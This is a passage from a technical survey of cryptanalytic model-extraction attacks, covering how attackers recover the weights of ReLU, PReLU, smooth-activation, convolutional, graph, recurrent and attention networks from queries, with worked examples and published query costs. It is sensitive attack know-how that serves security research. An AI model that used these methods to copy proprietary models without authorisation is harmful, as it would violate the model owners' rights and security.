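| 1 | 64 of 64 | $2^{24.30}$ | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 64 of 64 | $2^{30.76}$ | 4.2 hours |
| 3 | 26 of 64 | $2^{32.18}$ | 6.6 hours |

The second layer would have taken an estimated 1,479 hours with the older method. The new methods reduce computation but not the number of queries. The first layer required about 3,000 dual points and the second about 300,000. This hundredfold increase is consistent with the objection about neurons that rarely switch, but a second-layer neuron also needs more dual points because inactive neurons hide some of its weights.

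### Signs in narrowing layers

Canales-Martínez and Santos extended the 2025 attack to the output layer and sped up the recovery of contractive layers, which have fewer neurons than the layer before. Chen and colleagues describe one of their methods as a label-only version of the system of equations used to find signs.

The system carries over because a normal to the decision boundary is the gradient up to a factor, and multiplying by a factor leaves zero coefficients at zero. In the three-input network, the normal $(2, 2, -1)$ at $(0.95, -1, -0.1)$ satisfies

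$$(2, 2, -1) = 1 \cdot (1, 2, -1) + 1 \cdot (1, 0, 0) + 0 \cdot (0, 1, 0).$$

The third neuron's coefficient is zero, so the neuron is inactive there, which lets the attacker choose its sign. As with raw outputs, the attacker needs at least as many degrees of freedom as the layer has neurons. A narrowing layer makes this more likely but does not guarantee it.

The polynomial cost that Canales-Martínez and Santos give for the combined attack still relies on finding dual points for every neuron.

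### Signs from normals already measured

The 2025 sign test got some signs in the deeper layers wrong when Chen and colleagues ran it on their $64\text{-}64^{(4)}\text{-}10$ network. The later paper *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* by Ito, Miura and Todo replaces the walks along the boundary with a calculation on normals the attacker already has.

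At a dual point, the normal on the active side contains a multiple of the target neuron's weights that is missing on the inactive side. The size and direction of this contribution vary from one dual point to another. Over many dual points, the cosine between the signature and the normal therefore varies more on the active side. With $r$ degrees of freedom and $m$ other active neurons, an idealised model gives variances of

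$$\frac{1}{r} \quad \text{(inactive side)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{m} \quad \text{(active side)}.$$

If $r$ and $m$ are equal, the active side has twice the variance.

The plain version works poorly in trained networks because earlier layers stretch some directions more than others and many neurons have similar weights. The researchers correct for both before computing the cosines. They tested this on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 dual points per neuron. Excluding persistent and dead neurons, they recovered 506 of 510 signs correctly in layers two to five. The boundary walks had needed far more dual points in such layers.

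This allowed the whole attack to run from labels alone on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The attack used cross-layer extraction to fill in missing weights and recovered every neuron except dead and almost dead ones. The copies matched their targets' labels on more than 98% of 100,000 normally distributed inputs.

### Polynomial on paper, in queries and in hours

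The 2025 attack, completed by the output-layer method, is polynomial in theory if dual points for every neuron can be found with polynomially many queries. Ito and colleagues reject that premise for deep trained networks, though they find no error in the derivation itself.

Measurement is needed to tell whether the number of queries actually grows polynomially. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it rose from about 21 million for the first layer to 1.8 billion for the second and 4.9 billion for less than half of the third. Three layers of one network are too few to distinguish exponential growth from a steep polynomial.

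Whether an attack is polynomial or exponential does not determine whether it finishes in hours. The 2025 sorting method is polynomial, but would have taken an estimated 847 hours for 2,000 dual points. The exponential search from 2024 finished within hours because its targets had at most four hidden neurons. Query speed also limits attacks, since collecting the dual points for the end-to-end attack would take two months at 1,000 queries per second.

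## Networks with leaky or smooth activation functions

Every attack described so far relies on the bend that a ReLU produces when it switches, and Carlini and colleagues thought this bend was indispensable. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected their own attack to carry over to leaky ReLU, which also bends, but not to smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which have no critical points. In 2019, Rolnick and Körding had thought a continuous version of their method might work for sigmoid-like functions. Attacks published in 2026 recover weights without a bend.

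### When the negative side leaks

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant $\alpha$, often 0.01, where a ReLU would replace them with zero:

$$\sigma_\alpha(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > 0,\\ \alpha z & \text{if } z \le 0.\end{cases}$$

PReLU (parametric ReLU) uses the same formula but learns $\alpha$ during training. At a critical point of a neuron with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $c$, the gradient changes by $(1-\alpha)\,c\,w$ instead of $c\,w$. This change still gives the signature unless $\alpha = 1$.

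The leak matters more in deeper layers. An inactive leaky neuron still passes on its input, scaled down by $\alpha$, whereas an inactive ReLU outputs zero. The diagonal matrices inside $\Gamma$ therefore contain 1 and $\alpha$ instead of 1 and 0, so they never lower the rank of $\Gamma$. If the layers don't widen and the weight matrices have full rank, one critical point can give a complete signature, which removes the need to merge partial ones.

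Weak signals are harder to measure, though. Biswas and colleagues prove a bound for label-only attacks that shows the cost. If the smallest non-zero singular value of the exact matrix of crease directions is $\delta$ and the total error in the measured one is $\varepsilon$, the angle $\theta$ between the recovered and the true signature satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

A direction that reaches the target layer only through inactive neurons is multiplied by $\alpha$ at each layer. With $\alpha = 0.01$, two such layers could make $\delta$ ten thousand times smaller.

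Leaks can make extraction harder in another way. A copy can leave out a dead ReLU neuron, but a leaky neuron that is never active still passes on $\alpha z$ at every input and has no critical points to find. It is as troublesome as the persistent neurons that made cross-layer extraction necessary.

### Finding the slope and the sign together

In a PReLU network the attacker also has to find the slopes. The two-neuron network from the 2020 attack shows how this can work if its neurons get slopes of 0.1 and 0.25:

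$$f = 3\,\sigma_{0.1}(2x_1 - x_2 + 1) - 2\,\sigma_{0.25}(x_1 + x_2 - 2) + 0.5.$$

Along the line $x_2 = 0$, the gradient is $(0.1, -0.8)$ up to $x_1 = -0.5$, then $(5.5, -3.5)$ up to $x_1 = 2$, and $(4, -5)$ beyond. The two changes are $(5.4, -2.7)$ and $(-1.5, -1.5)$, so the signatures are $(1, -0.5)$ and $(1, 1)$, as before. The attacker now writes each gradient as a combination of the signatures:

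$$\begin{aligned}
(0.1, -0.8) &= 0.6\,(1, -0.5) - 0.5\,(1, 1),\\
(5.5, -3.5) &= 6\,(1, -0.5) - 0.5\,(1, 1),\\
(4, -5) &= 6\,(1, -0.5) - 2\,(1, 1).
\end{aligned}$$

The first neuron's coefficient changes from 0.6 to 6, which gives a slope of 0.6/6 = 0.1. The second neuron's changes from $-0.5$ to $-2$, which gives a slope of 0.25. If all slopes are below 1, the active side is the one whose coefficient has the larger absolute value, and this determines the neuron's sign. In a ReLU network, the attacker would identify the inactive side by its zero coefficient, but neither neuron has one here.

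The calculation also works in a deeper layer if the attacker has enough degrees of freedom, because crossing one critical surface leaves the other coefficients unchanged. It can work even when the network returns only class labels. A normal to the decision boundary then gives the coefficients only up to a common factor, but the attacker can use the coefficients of the neurons that did not switch to put the two sides on the same scale.

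*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks on PReLU networks that use either the raw outputs or only the $m$ highest scores. The networks attacked included some trained on handwritten digits. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adds attacks on leaky ReLU networks and extends the PReLU attack to the hard-label setting. The 2024 hard-label attack on ReLU networks could not be used unchanged because it needs boundary points where only one neuron affects the output, and a leaky neuron still affects the output when its input is negative.

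The restriction to slopes below 1 is awkward, because training can push a PReLU slope above 1. The sign is then no longer unique:

$$\sigma_\alpha(-z) = -\alpha\,\sigma_{1/\alpha}(z) \quad \text{for } \alpha \ne 0.$$

Negating a neuron's incoming weights, replacing its slope $\alpha$ by $1/\alpha$, and adjusting its outgoing weight leaves the network's function unchanged. In the example, the first neuron could equally have a slope of 10 and be active on the left. An attacker who accepts either version does not need to determine the sign. This is presumably the change that *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls flip-and-scaling and uses to lift the restriction in the hard-label setting.

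Ma and colleagues also remove a second restriction, which had kept earlier attacks from working on expansive PReLU networks. A leak preserves the attacker's degrees of freedom but doesn't add any. Suppose two inputs feed three neurons with the values $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$. Where all three are active, their outputs satisfy $h_3 = h_1 + h_2$, so a neuron in the next layer with weights $(1, 1, 0)$ behaves like one with weights $(0, 0, 1)$. Where only $x_1$ is negative and the slope is 0.1, the relation becomes $h_3 = 10h_1 + h_2$, and the two neurons differ. Ma and colleagues give the exact number of linear constraints on the internal values of expansive networks, along with a signature recovery method that handles these constraints, which they tested on several hundred such networks.

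### Leaky ReLU against ReLU with help from the target

Biswas and colleagues compared leaky ReLU with ReLU by adapting the code of the 2025 hard-label attack. They ran it with eight search seeds on their largest synthetic network. In the deepest hidden layer, it recovered 51 to 57 neurons with leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. This would be expected if leaks preserve signals that ReLU sets to zero, but leaky ReLU did not have the advantage in every layer and architecture.

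An attacker with only labels could not have run this experiment. The program used exact gradients and gaps between logits to search for dual points, and the true hidden activations to sort them. It recovered deeper layers using the true weights of all earlier ones, so errors from earlier layers could not accumulate. It also checked recovered directions against the true weights to decide which to accept. The comparison is useful evidence of how much information deep dual points carry under favourable conditions.

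Biswas and colleagues then used the recovered directions as the starting point for training a copy. They searched for signs with simulated annealing and parallel tempering, two randomised search methods that sometimes accept a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. They estimated the biases from dual points, fitted an output layer and trained the rest on the target's labels, while limiting how much the recovered rows could change. Over 40 runs on the two smallest synthetic networks, the copies agreed with their targets on 98.90% to 99.92% of 5,000 held-out inputs. For two targets trained on CIFAR-10, agreement was only 56.40% and 58.29%. These copies still did better than copies trained in the ordinary way on the target's labels on three measures of functional agreement, but they are far from functionally equivalent to their targets.

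### Other functions and what marks their transitions

Qi and colleagues also attacked HardTanh, the step function and ELU, which need different treatment. Asselineau and colleagues cover SELU, the sigmoid, SiLU and GELU, among others. The table shows how a neuron's output behaves around zero, with ELU at its usual setting.

| Function | Slope far below zero | Slope far above zero | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
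| ReLU | 0 | 1 | bend |
| Leaky ReLU, PReLU | $\alpha$ | 1 | bend |
| HardTanh | 0 | 0 | two bends, at −1 and 1 |
| Step | 0 | 0 | jump in the value |
| ELU | 0 | 1 | jump in the second derivative |
| SELU | 0 | about 1.05 | bend, with a curve on the negative side |
| Sigmoid | 0 | 0 | smooth rise from 0 to 1 |
| SiLU, GELU | 0 | 1 | smooth curve |

HardTanh clips its input to the range from −1 to 1, which lets the attacker measure the size of a neuron's weights. If a first-layer neuron bends at $x_1 = 1$ and again at $x_1 = 5$ as only $x_1$ varies, its input to HardTanh has changed by 2 over a distance of 4, so its weight on $x_1$ has size 0.5. With ReLU, this scale is arbitrary. The attacker doesn't need the neuron's overall sign, because negating a HardTanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

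The step function gives the attacker less information because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The attacker therefore has to locate many jumps and fit a hyperplane through them. In deeper layers, the inputs are only zeros and ones, so a range of weights can give the same outputs.

ELU equals $z$ for positive values and $e^z - 1$ otherwise. Its slope is 1 on both sides of zero, so there is no bend, but its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 as $z$ becomes positive. Only the negative side is curved, so the curvature also identifies the inactive side.

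### What replaces the critical point

SiLU multiplies $z$ by the sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. GELU multiplies it by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Both look like a ReLU with a rounded corner. At $z = 6$, SiLU differs from $z$ by about 0.015 and GELU by about $6 \times 10^{-9}$.

Asselineau and colleagues' attack recovers both weights and biases from networks whose activation functions become almost linear outside a narrow zone. It compares neighbouring linear zones and uses higher-order derivatives, so it works without a point where the slope jumps.

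The two-neuron network, now with SiLU in place of ReLU, is enough to see why these measurements contain the weights:

$$f = 3\,\mathrm{SiLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 1) - 2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2) + 0.5.$$

Along the line $x_2 = 0$, the neurons' transitions are centred on $x_1 = -0.5$ and $x_1 = 2$, so close together that their curved zones overlap. The attacker can avoid this by choosing a line further out, such as $x_2 = -100$, where the transitions are centred on $x_1 = -50.5$ and $x_1 = 102$. The curved zones are as narrow as before, and between them the output is linear to within rounding. The gradients in the three linear zones are $(0, 0)$, $(6, -3)$ and $(4, -5)$, exactly as with ReLU, and their differences give the signatures.

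Extending the linear pieces also gives the bias. On the left, $f = 0.5$, and in the middle, $f = 6x_1 + 303.5$. The two lines meet at $x_1 = -50.5$, where the first neuron's value is zero, even though the output curves near that point.

Inside the curved zone, second derivatives provide the signature without any comparison of zones. A neuron contributes $c\,\phi''(z)\,w_i w_j$ to the second derivative along inputs $i$ and $j$, where $\phi$ is the activation function. Neurons in their linear zones contribute nothing. At $(-50.5, -100)$, the matrix of second derivatives is

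$$3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -3 \\ -3 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and each row is a multiple of $(1, -0.5)$.

Together, the two measurements give the original sizes of the weights, which an attacker can't recover for a ReLU. The gradient's change along $x_1$ has size $|c\,w_1| = 6$, and the second derivative is $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,w_1^2 = 6$. Dividing the second derivative by the size of the gradient's change gives $|w_1|/2 = 1$, so $|w_1| = 2$ and $c = 3$. This works because rescaling a SiLU neuron's weights changes the width of its curve, which the attacker can measure.

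Recovering signs remains a separate problem for SiLU and GELU. Both satisfy $\phi(-z) = \phi(z) - z$, as ReLU does, so flipping a neuron's sign leaves its curvature unchanged and adds only a linear term. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) credits Asselineau and colleagues with naming this kind of property affine symmetry and analysing the ambiguity it causes. In a linear zone, the system of equations used to recover ReLU signs still applies if there are enough degrees of freedom.

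The sigmoid is flat on both sides, so comparing the gradients there reveals nothing. But in a network with one hidden layer, if all the other neurons are in flat zones, the gradient in the remaining neuron's curved zone is already a multiple of its weights. The attacker also doesn't need to find the neuron's sign, because changing its outgoing weight and the next bias can offset a sign flip. This may partly explain why Asselineau and colleagues found signatures easier to recover for several activation functions than for ReLU. In deeper networks, flat zones hinder extraction because a saturated earlier layer lets almost no change through.

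Asselineau and colleagues show that an attacker can identify a secret activation function by querying the network. They conclude that neither keeping the function secret nor making it smooth gives effective protection.

### When many curves overlap

The worked example depends on inputs far from the origin, where the linear zones are wide. If an attacker has to stay near ordinary data, many neurons may be in their curved zones at once. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, deal with this case for a single hidden layer with GELU or SiLU. The matrix of second derivatives for output $r$ is then a sum over all the neurons:

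$$H_r(x) = \sum_j c_{rj}\,\phi''(z_j)\,w_j w_j^\top.$$

The second derivatives of each output combine the same matrices $w_j w_j^\top$ in different proportions, and the attack searches for one set of directions that fits all the outputs. Measuring these derivatives at one point takes $2d^2 + 1$ queries for $d$ inputs, or 8,193 for 64 inputs, and the same queries work for every output. Hasan and Vassilev point out that mathematicians had already recovered weights of smooth networks from such derivatives, though not as an attack on trained transformer blocks.

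They tested the method on feed-forward blocks inside image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. From 16 matrices, the average cosine between recovered and true directions was 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU. These correspond to angles of about 23 and 20 degrees, so the recovery is much rougher than in the ReLU attacks. After they fitted the remaining parameters and put the copied block back into the classifier, it gave the same label as the original classifier on more than 92% of images.

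Many language models use gated units, which multiply an activated value by a second learned value, so the attack by Asselineau and colleagues does not cover them. Shi and Fu recover such blocks by querying both $x$ and $-x$. For a SiLU gate, half the difference of the two outputs does not depend on the gate's sign, while half their sum depends on it linearly, which separates the sign from the other unknowns. On six layers of a Qwen language model, restricted to 128 outputs and computed in high precision, the median error of the copied block's output was between $3.9 \times 10^{-8}$ and $8.8 \times 10^{-6}$. In four experiments at ordinary machine precisions, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and none of them reproduced every stored weight.

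Both attacks on transformer blocks require direct access to the block's inputs and outputs. Shi and Fu say that obtaining a block's responses from a complete model's final outputs is an unsolved problem.

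## Convolutional, graph and recurrent networks, and unknown architectures

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input and computes one value at each position. Treating each position as a separate neuron, with zero weights outside the filter's window, turns the layer into an ordinary weight matrix. For this reason, Canales-Martínez and colleagues said in 2024 that their attack works on convolutional networks without modification. Several teams still published dedicated attacks in 2026. The matrix view doesn't use the fact that all positions share the same weights, and it leaves out max pooling, an extra nonlinear step in many image classifiers.

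### One filter, many neurons

Take a one-dimensional filter with weights $(2, -1, 3)$ and bias $-1$, applied to six inputs. It fits in four positions, and at position $i$ its value is

$$y_i = 2x_i - x_{i+1} + 3x_{i+2} - 1.$$

As a matrix, the layer is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 3 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 2 & -1 & 3 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 2 & -1 & 3 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 & -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A fully connected layer of this size has 24 weights and four biases, all different. The filter has three weights and one bias, shared across all four positions. An attack that ignores this sharing has to find critical points for all four neurons and determine four signs, while one that uses it only has to find a critical point at one position and determine one sign.

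Sharing also helps to fill gaps in deeper layers, where inactive neurons hide some of the weights. Suppose one critical point of the first neuron gives $(2, -1, \cdot)$ and one of the fourth gives $(\cdot, 1, -3)$. Both describe the same filter, so the attacker can multiply the second by $-1$ and combine them to obtain $(2, -1, 3)$. In a fully connected layer, the attacker could not combine them because the two neurons would have separate weights.

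The reduction is much larger in real networks. LeNet-5, a 1998 classifier for handwritten digits, applies six 5-by-5 filters to an image of 1,024 pixels. Its first layer has 4,704 neurons and a matrix of 4.8 million entries, but only 156 parameters. The layer is also strongly expansive, so the attacker can move its 4,704 values in at most 1,024 independent directions. Sign methods that need full control over a layer therefore fail even at this first layer, but the attacker has only six signs to find, one for each filter.

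### Average pooling

A pooling step usually follows the ReLUs and shrinks the layer's output by replacing each small window, often 2 by 2, with a single number. Average pooling takes the mean of the window. This is linear, so it creates no new bends, and the attacker can treat it as part of the next layer's matrix. If the attacker sees raw outputs, the existing attacks carry over to such networks fairly directly.

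In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026) attacked networks with average pooling using only class labels. They write a two-dimensional convolution as a matrix of repeating blocks, each constant along its diagonals, and group dual points by filter instead of by neuron. The method handles multiple filters and channels, which are the grids of values that different filters produce. The worst relative error was $2^{-17.75}$, and their optimisations made the attack up to about 600 times faster. According to a later comparison, the attack on the second convolutional layer of LeNet-5 takes about 5.4 billion queries and 191 hours.

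### What max pooling hides and what it gives away

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window. Suppose the example network keeps the larger of $y_1$ and $y_2$ after the ReLU, and likewise for $y_3$ and $y_4$. If the first four inputs are $(1, 1, 0, 1)$, then $y_1 = 0$, so the first neuron is at a critical point. But $y_2 = 4$, so pooling discards the first neuron's output and the network's output does not bend. If the fourth input is $-1$ instead, $y_2$ is $-2$ and the network's output bends.

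Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, found that visible critical points of this kind are relatively rare. Their attack on raw outputs therefore relies mainly on another kind of bend, which pooling itself creates. If the first four inputs are all 1, then $y_1 = y_2 = 3$. A small step one way makes pooling select $y_1$, and a step the other way makes it select $y_2$. The output's gradient changes by a multiple of the difference between the two neurons' weights:

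$$(2, -1, 3, 0) - (0, 2, -1, 3) = (2, -3, 4, -3).$$

For a filter $(a, b, c)$ this difference is $(a,\; b - a,\; c - b,\; -c)$. The attacker reads off $a = 2$, then $b = 2 - 3 = -1$ and $c = -1 + 4 = 3$, and the last entry confirms $c$. Chen and colleagues call such an input a pooling switching point. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026), in *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling*, likewise treat max pooling as an extension of the ReLU, which is easy to see from the identity

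$$\max(y_1, y_2) = y_2 + \max(y_1 - y_2,\, 0).$$

The bias cancels in the difference because both positions share it, so the attacker still needs one visible critical point to recover it. That point also determines the filter's sign. Suppose the attacker has the sign-flipped filter $(-2, 1, -3)$ and finds the visible critical point with inputs $(1, 1, 0, -1)$. For $y_1$ to be zero there, the bias would have to be 1, which makes $y_2 = 2$. Pooling would then have selected the second neuron and hidden the critical point. The sign must therefore be wrong, so the filter is $(2, -1, 3)$ with bias $-1$. If visible critical points are hard to find at random, the attacker can use the recovered filter to predict where to search for one.

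### What the convolutional attacks recovered

The number of queries Chen and colleagues' attack needs rises steeply with the number of channels. A network with a single 3-by-3 filter took about 1,000 queries, and one with two layers of a single 5-by-5 filter each took 34,000. The two convolutional layers of LeNet-5, with six and 16 output channels, took 164 million, or about 64,000 per parameter. The attack also recovered every parameter of a reduced LeNet-5, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer of 20 neurons, using about 210 million queries. On the full LeNet-5, it recovered both convolutional layers but only 93.33% of the weights in the first fully connected layer, which corresponds to 112 of 120 neurons, because some neurons there were dead or persistent.

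The same team's follow-up, the algebraic attack that sorts dual points by approximate signatures, extended this to class labels. In a convolutional network, Chen and colleagues can match dual points from different positions and pooling windows, as long as they come from the same filter. The table compares the results for LeNet-5.

| Attack | Oracle returns | Pooling | Convolutional layers | Queries | Hours | Largest parameter error |
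|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | label | average | second | $2^{32.34}$ | 191 | $2^{-17.75}$ |
| Chen and colleagues, first attack | raw output | max | both | $2^{27.29}$ | 42 | $2^{-27.31}$ |
| Chen and colleagues, follow-up | label | max | both | $2^{30.96}$ | 13 | $2^{-36.18}$ |

With the scores hidden, the attack needed about 13 times as many queries but was no slower or less precise. The times come from different papers and probably different computers, so comparing them is a poor way to judge how much of the improvement is due to the method.

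Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, returned to average pooling and, assuming a known architecture, ran the whole attack from labels to a finished copy. They recover each channel's signature from dual points by singular value decomposition, resolve the channel signs, and move the remaining scale factors into later layers. One step searches a retained set of candidates, and the method presumably assumes that this set contains the correct ones. On variants of networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the copies gave the same label as the target on every test input, which is weaker evidence of recovery than a small parameter error.

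All the LeNet-5 results are for a network with two convolutional layers. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues worked on a compact VGG-style network trained on CIFAR-10. VGG is a family of deeper image classifiers. To decide which layer a critical point comes from, they use its receptive field, the patch of the image that can affect a given neuron. This patch grows with depth, so many points from the wrong layer are easy to discard, and the attack takes far less work than treating the network as a large, sparse, fully connected one.

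### Message passing in graph networks

A graph neural network takes as input a graph, such as a citation network, in which every node has a list of features. In each layer, every node combines its values with its neighbours' values, a step called message passing. The layer then applies the same weights and ReLUs at every node.

Suppose a node gives weight 0.5 to its own features $u$ and 0.25 to a neighbour's features $v$. A neuron with weights $w$ then has the value

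$$w \cdot (0.5u + 0.25v) + b.$$

Changing $u$ reveals a multiple of $0.5w$, and changing $v$ reveals a multiple of $0.25w$. Either is enough to recover the signature. But each measurement combines a mixing weight, which the attacker may not know, with the neuron's own unknown scale, and a negative mixing weight would reverse the neuron's apparent sign.

In *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) extract graph neural networks from labels alone, querying two nodes at a time in a fixed order. They find the signs by comparing distances on the active and inactive sides, and prove that the remaining scale factors cancel at the output layer, so the attacker need not determine them. Their target networks had up to 10,660 parameters and classified papers in a public citation network. A copy made with 48.68 million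 node queries matched the target's label on all 8,171 nodes they checked.

### One matrix used at every time step

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, which it updates with the same weights at every step. A single-neuron example is

$$h_t = \max(x_t + 0.5h_{t-1},\, 0).$$

Two steps of this look like a feedforward network with two layers, which an attacker can extract by the usual methods. Those methods don't determine each neuron's scale, so the attacker might recover the first step correctly but the second as $\max(4x_2 + 2h_1,\, 0)$, which is four times the true value. The two-layer copy is still accurate because its output layer can divide by four, but it fails as a recurrent network because a recurrent weight of 2 would double the state at each step instead of halving it. The attacker can detect the mismatch by comparing the two input weights,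 1 and 4, and divide by 4 to restore the recurrent weight of 0.5. With more neurons, their order can also differ between steps.

Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, call this correction recurrent parameter alignment. They choose inputs that make the recurrent network equivalent to feedforward networks whose depth depends on the number of recurrent layers, not on sequence length. Stacked recurrent layers are harder because one of the equivalent networks has interacting branches, and the usual sign recovery fails there. In that case, the attack uses the input weights already recovered to sort the remaining measurements. The attack worked end to end on five architectures with up to three recurrent layers, from both raw outputs and labels. Another test with raw outputs lengthened the sequences from 20 to 1,024 items and kept the target parameters the same.

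### Finding the widths and the depth

Knowing the architecture matters at one step in most of these attacks. After sorting critical points into groups, the attacker keeps the largest groups, one for each neuron in the layer, and discards the rest as false. Without the layer's width, the attacker does not know how many groups to keep.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* solves this for fully connected ReLU networks with raw outputs, given only the numbers of inputs and outputs. The attack guesses a width of 1, partly runs the extraction, and raises the guess until a telltale pattern appears. There are two such patterns:

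- **Zeros in the next layer.** If the attacker assumes 23 neurons where there are 20, three of them are false. The target's output does not depend on them, so every weight vector recovered in the next layer ends in three zeros. If the guess is too low, the equations omit real neurons, and no common run of zeros appears.
- **An unchanged output.** In the 2020 sign test, either raising or lowering a neuron's value leaves the output as it was. If some neurons are missing from the guess, the attacker cannot hold them still, and both changes alter the output. This test requires layers that never widen.

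The attacker finds the depth by comparing the coefficient with which a neuron affects the output at different critical points of that neuron. This coefficient is the same at all of them only if the neuron is in the last hidden layer. In a 40-20-10-10-1 network, a neuron's coefficients typically differed by 99% of their average size in the first hidden layer and 81% in the second, but agreed to within a millionth in the third. To find the last hidden layer's width, the attacker adds neurons until a single affine function of their outputs reproduces the network's output. The fit's error was at least $2 \times 10^{-4}$ with fewer than ten neurons and fell to $4 \times 10^{-13}$ with ten.

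The attack found the correct architecture of every network tested, with up to three hidden layers. These included a 784-64-64-10 digit classifier, which took 2.5 hours and 14 million queries with the first test, and 44 minutes and 8 million queries with the second. The attacker can reuse most critical points from one guess to the next, which reduces the work that guessing adds. However, the first-test runs on three of the smaller networks were given the true neuron signs, so they were not end-to-end. The test for the last layer's width assumes that none of that layer's neurons are dead, though a copy can leave out dead neurons anyway.

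### Reading a convolutional layout from the zeros

To extract a convolutional network of unknown architecture, an attacker must find not only the layer widths but also the size of each filter, the stride (how far the filter moves between positions), any padding with zeros around the edge, the number of channels, and the kind of pooling. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, noticed that the vectors that existing attacks recover already contain all of this information, whether the attacks use raw outputs or labels.

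In the one-dimensional example, a visible critical point gives a vector such as $(0, 2, -1, 3, 0, 0)$. A fully connected neuron would normally have no zero weights, so the layer is convolutional. The three non-zero entries give the filter size, and the smallest shift between two such vectors gives the stride, which is 1 here. Padding would cut short some vectors at the edge. Vectors that are not multiples of one another, even when shifted to the same position, come from different filters, and the number of filters is the number of output channels.

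A vector such as $(2, -3, 4, -3, 0, 0)$ comes from a pooling switching point, which shows that the layer uses max pooling. The vector is the filter minus a copy of it shifted by one position. If no vector combines copies that are further apart, the pooling window covers two positions. These pairs of copies start only at positions 1 and 3, so the window moves two positions at a time. Average pooling creates no switching points, but it leaves blocks of equal numbers in the vectors recovered for the next layer.

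Liu and colleagues combined this with the two attacks on max pooling and recovered the architecture exactly for a small network and a LeNet-5 variant, both from raw outputs and from labels. Those networks differ only in their numbers of channels, so the team also built a network whose three convolutional layers used different filter sizes, strides, padding and pooling. From raw outputs, 700 critical points per layer were enough to identify every setting. On the small network, the analysis used about 214,000 of the 1.5 million queries the extraction already needed, and took 17 of the extraction's 159 seconds.

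The method assumes a general architecture in which convolutional layers come first, fully connected layers follow, and every activation is a ReLU. This architecture does not include skip connections, which many modern image classifiers use to add a layer's input back to its output.

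## Attention layers and transformers

The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, alternates feed-forward blocks with attention layers, which let the vectors at different positions in a sequence affect one another. Attention has no ReLU, so there are no bends to search for. An attacker who can query a single attention layer directly can still recover it with short sequences and some algebra, but reaching such a layer inside a complete model is much harder.

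### What an attention head computes

The input is a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with $d$ numbers each. In a language model, each vector represents a token, which is a word or part of a word. An attention head compares the last vector with every vector in the sequence and gives each position a score:

$$s_i = (Kx_i) \cdot (Qx_N).$$

The key matrix $K$ and the query matrix $Q$ contain learned weights. (The name has nothing to do with an attacker's queries.) Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the vectors and multiplies it by a third learned matrix, the value matrix $V$. Theoretical work often reduces the result to a single number with a readout vector $w$, which gives

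$$f(X) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_i \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad v = V^\top w.$$

The scores can also be written as $s_i = x_i^\top W x_N$ with $W = K^\top Q$, so the output depends on $K$ and $Q$ only through their product. Doubling $Q$ and halving $K$ leaves the output unchanged, as does replacing $K$ by $MK$ and $Q$ by $(M^{-1})^\top Q$ for any invertible matrix $M$. If $K$ and $Q$ have 128 rows, $M$ has 16,384 entries that no query can determine. An attack can therefore recover only $W$ and $v$, which is enough for a functionally equivalent copy.

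A multi-head layer runs several heads on the same input and adds up their contributions, so the order of the heads does not matter either. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) characterises when two multi-head layers give the same complete output.

### Recovering one head from two tokens

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah et al., 2026) gives the first provable algorithm for recovering a softmax attention head from queries. The attacker can submit sequences of any length, made of any real vectors, and receives the exact scalar output $f(X)$.

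A sequence of one token always gives that token weight 1, so the output is $x \cdot v$, and $d$ such queries reveal $v$. With two tokens, the ratio of the two weights depends only on the difference of their scores. Suppose $d = 2$, $v = (4, 1)$, and the attacker wants the entry $W_{12}$, which is $\ln 3$. Three outputs are enough:

| Sequence | Output |
|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | 1 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 5 |
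| $(1, 1)$, then $(0, 1)$ | 4 |

The last output is a weighted average of the other two, $4 = 5\alpha + 1(1 - \alpha)$, so the ratio of the weights is

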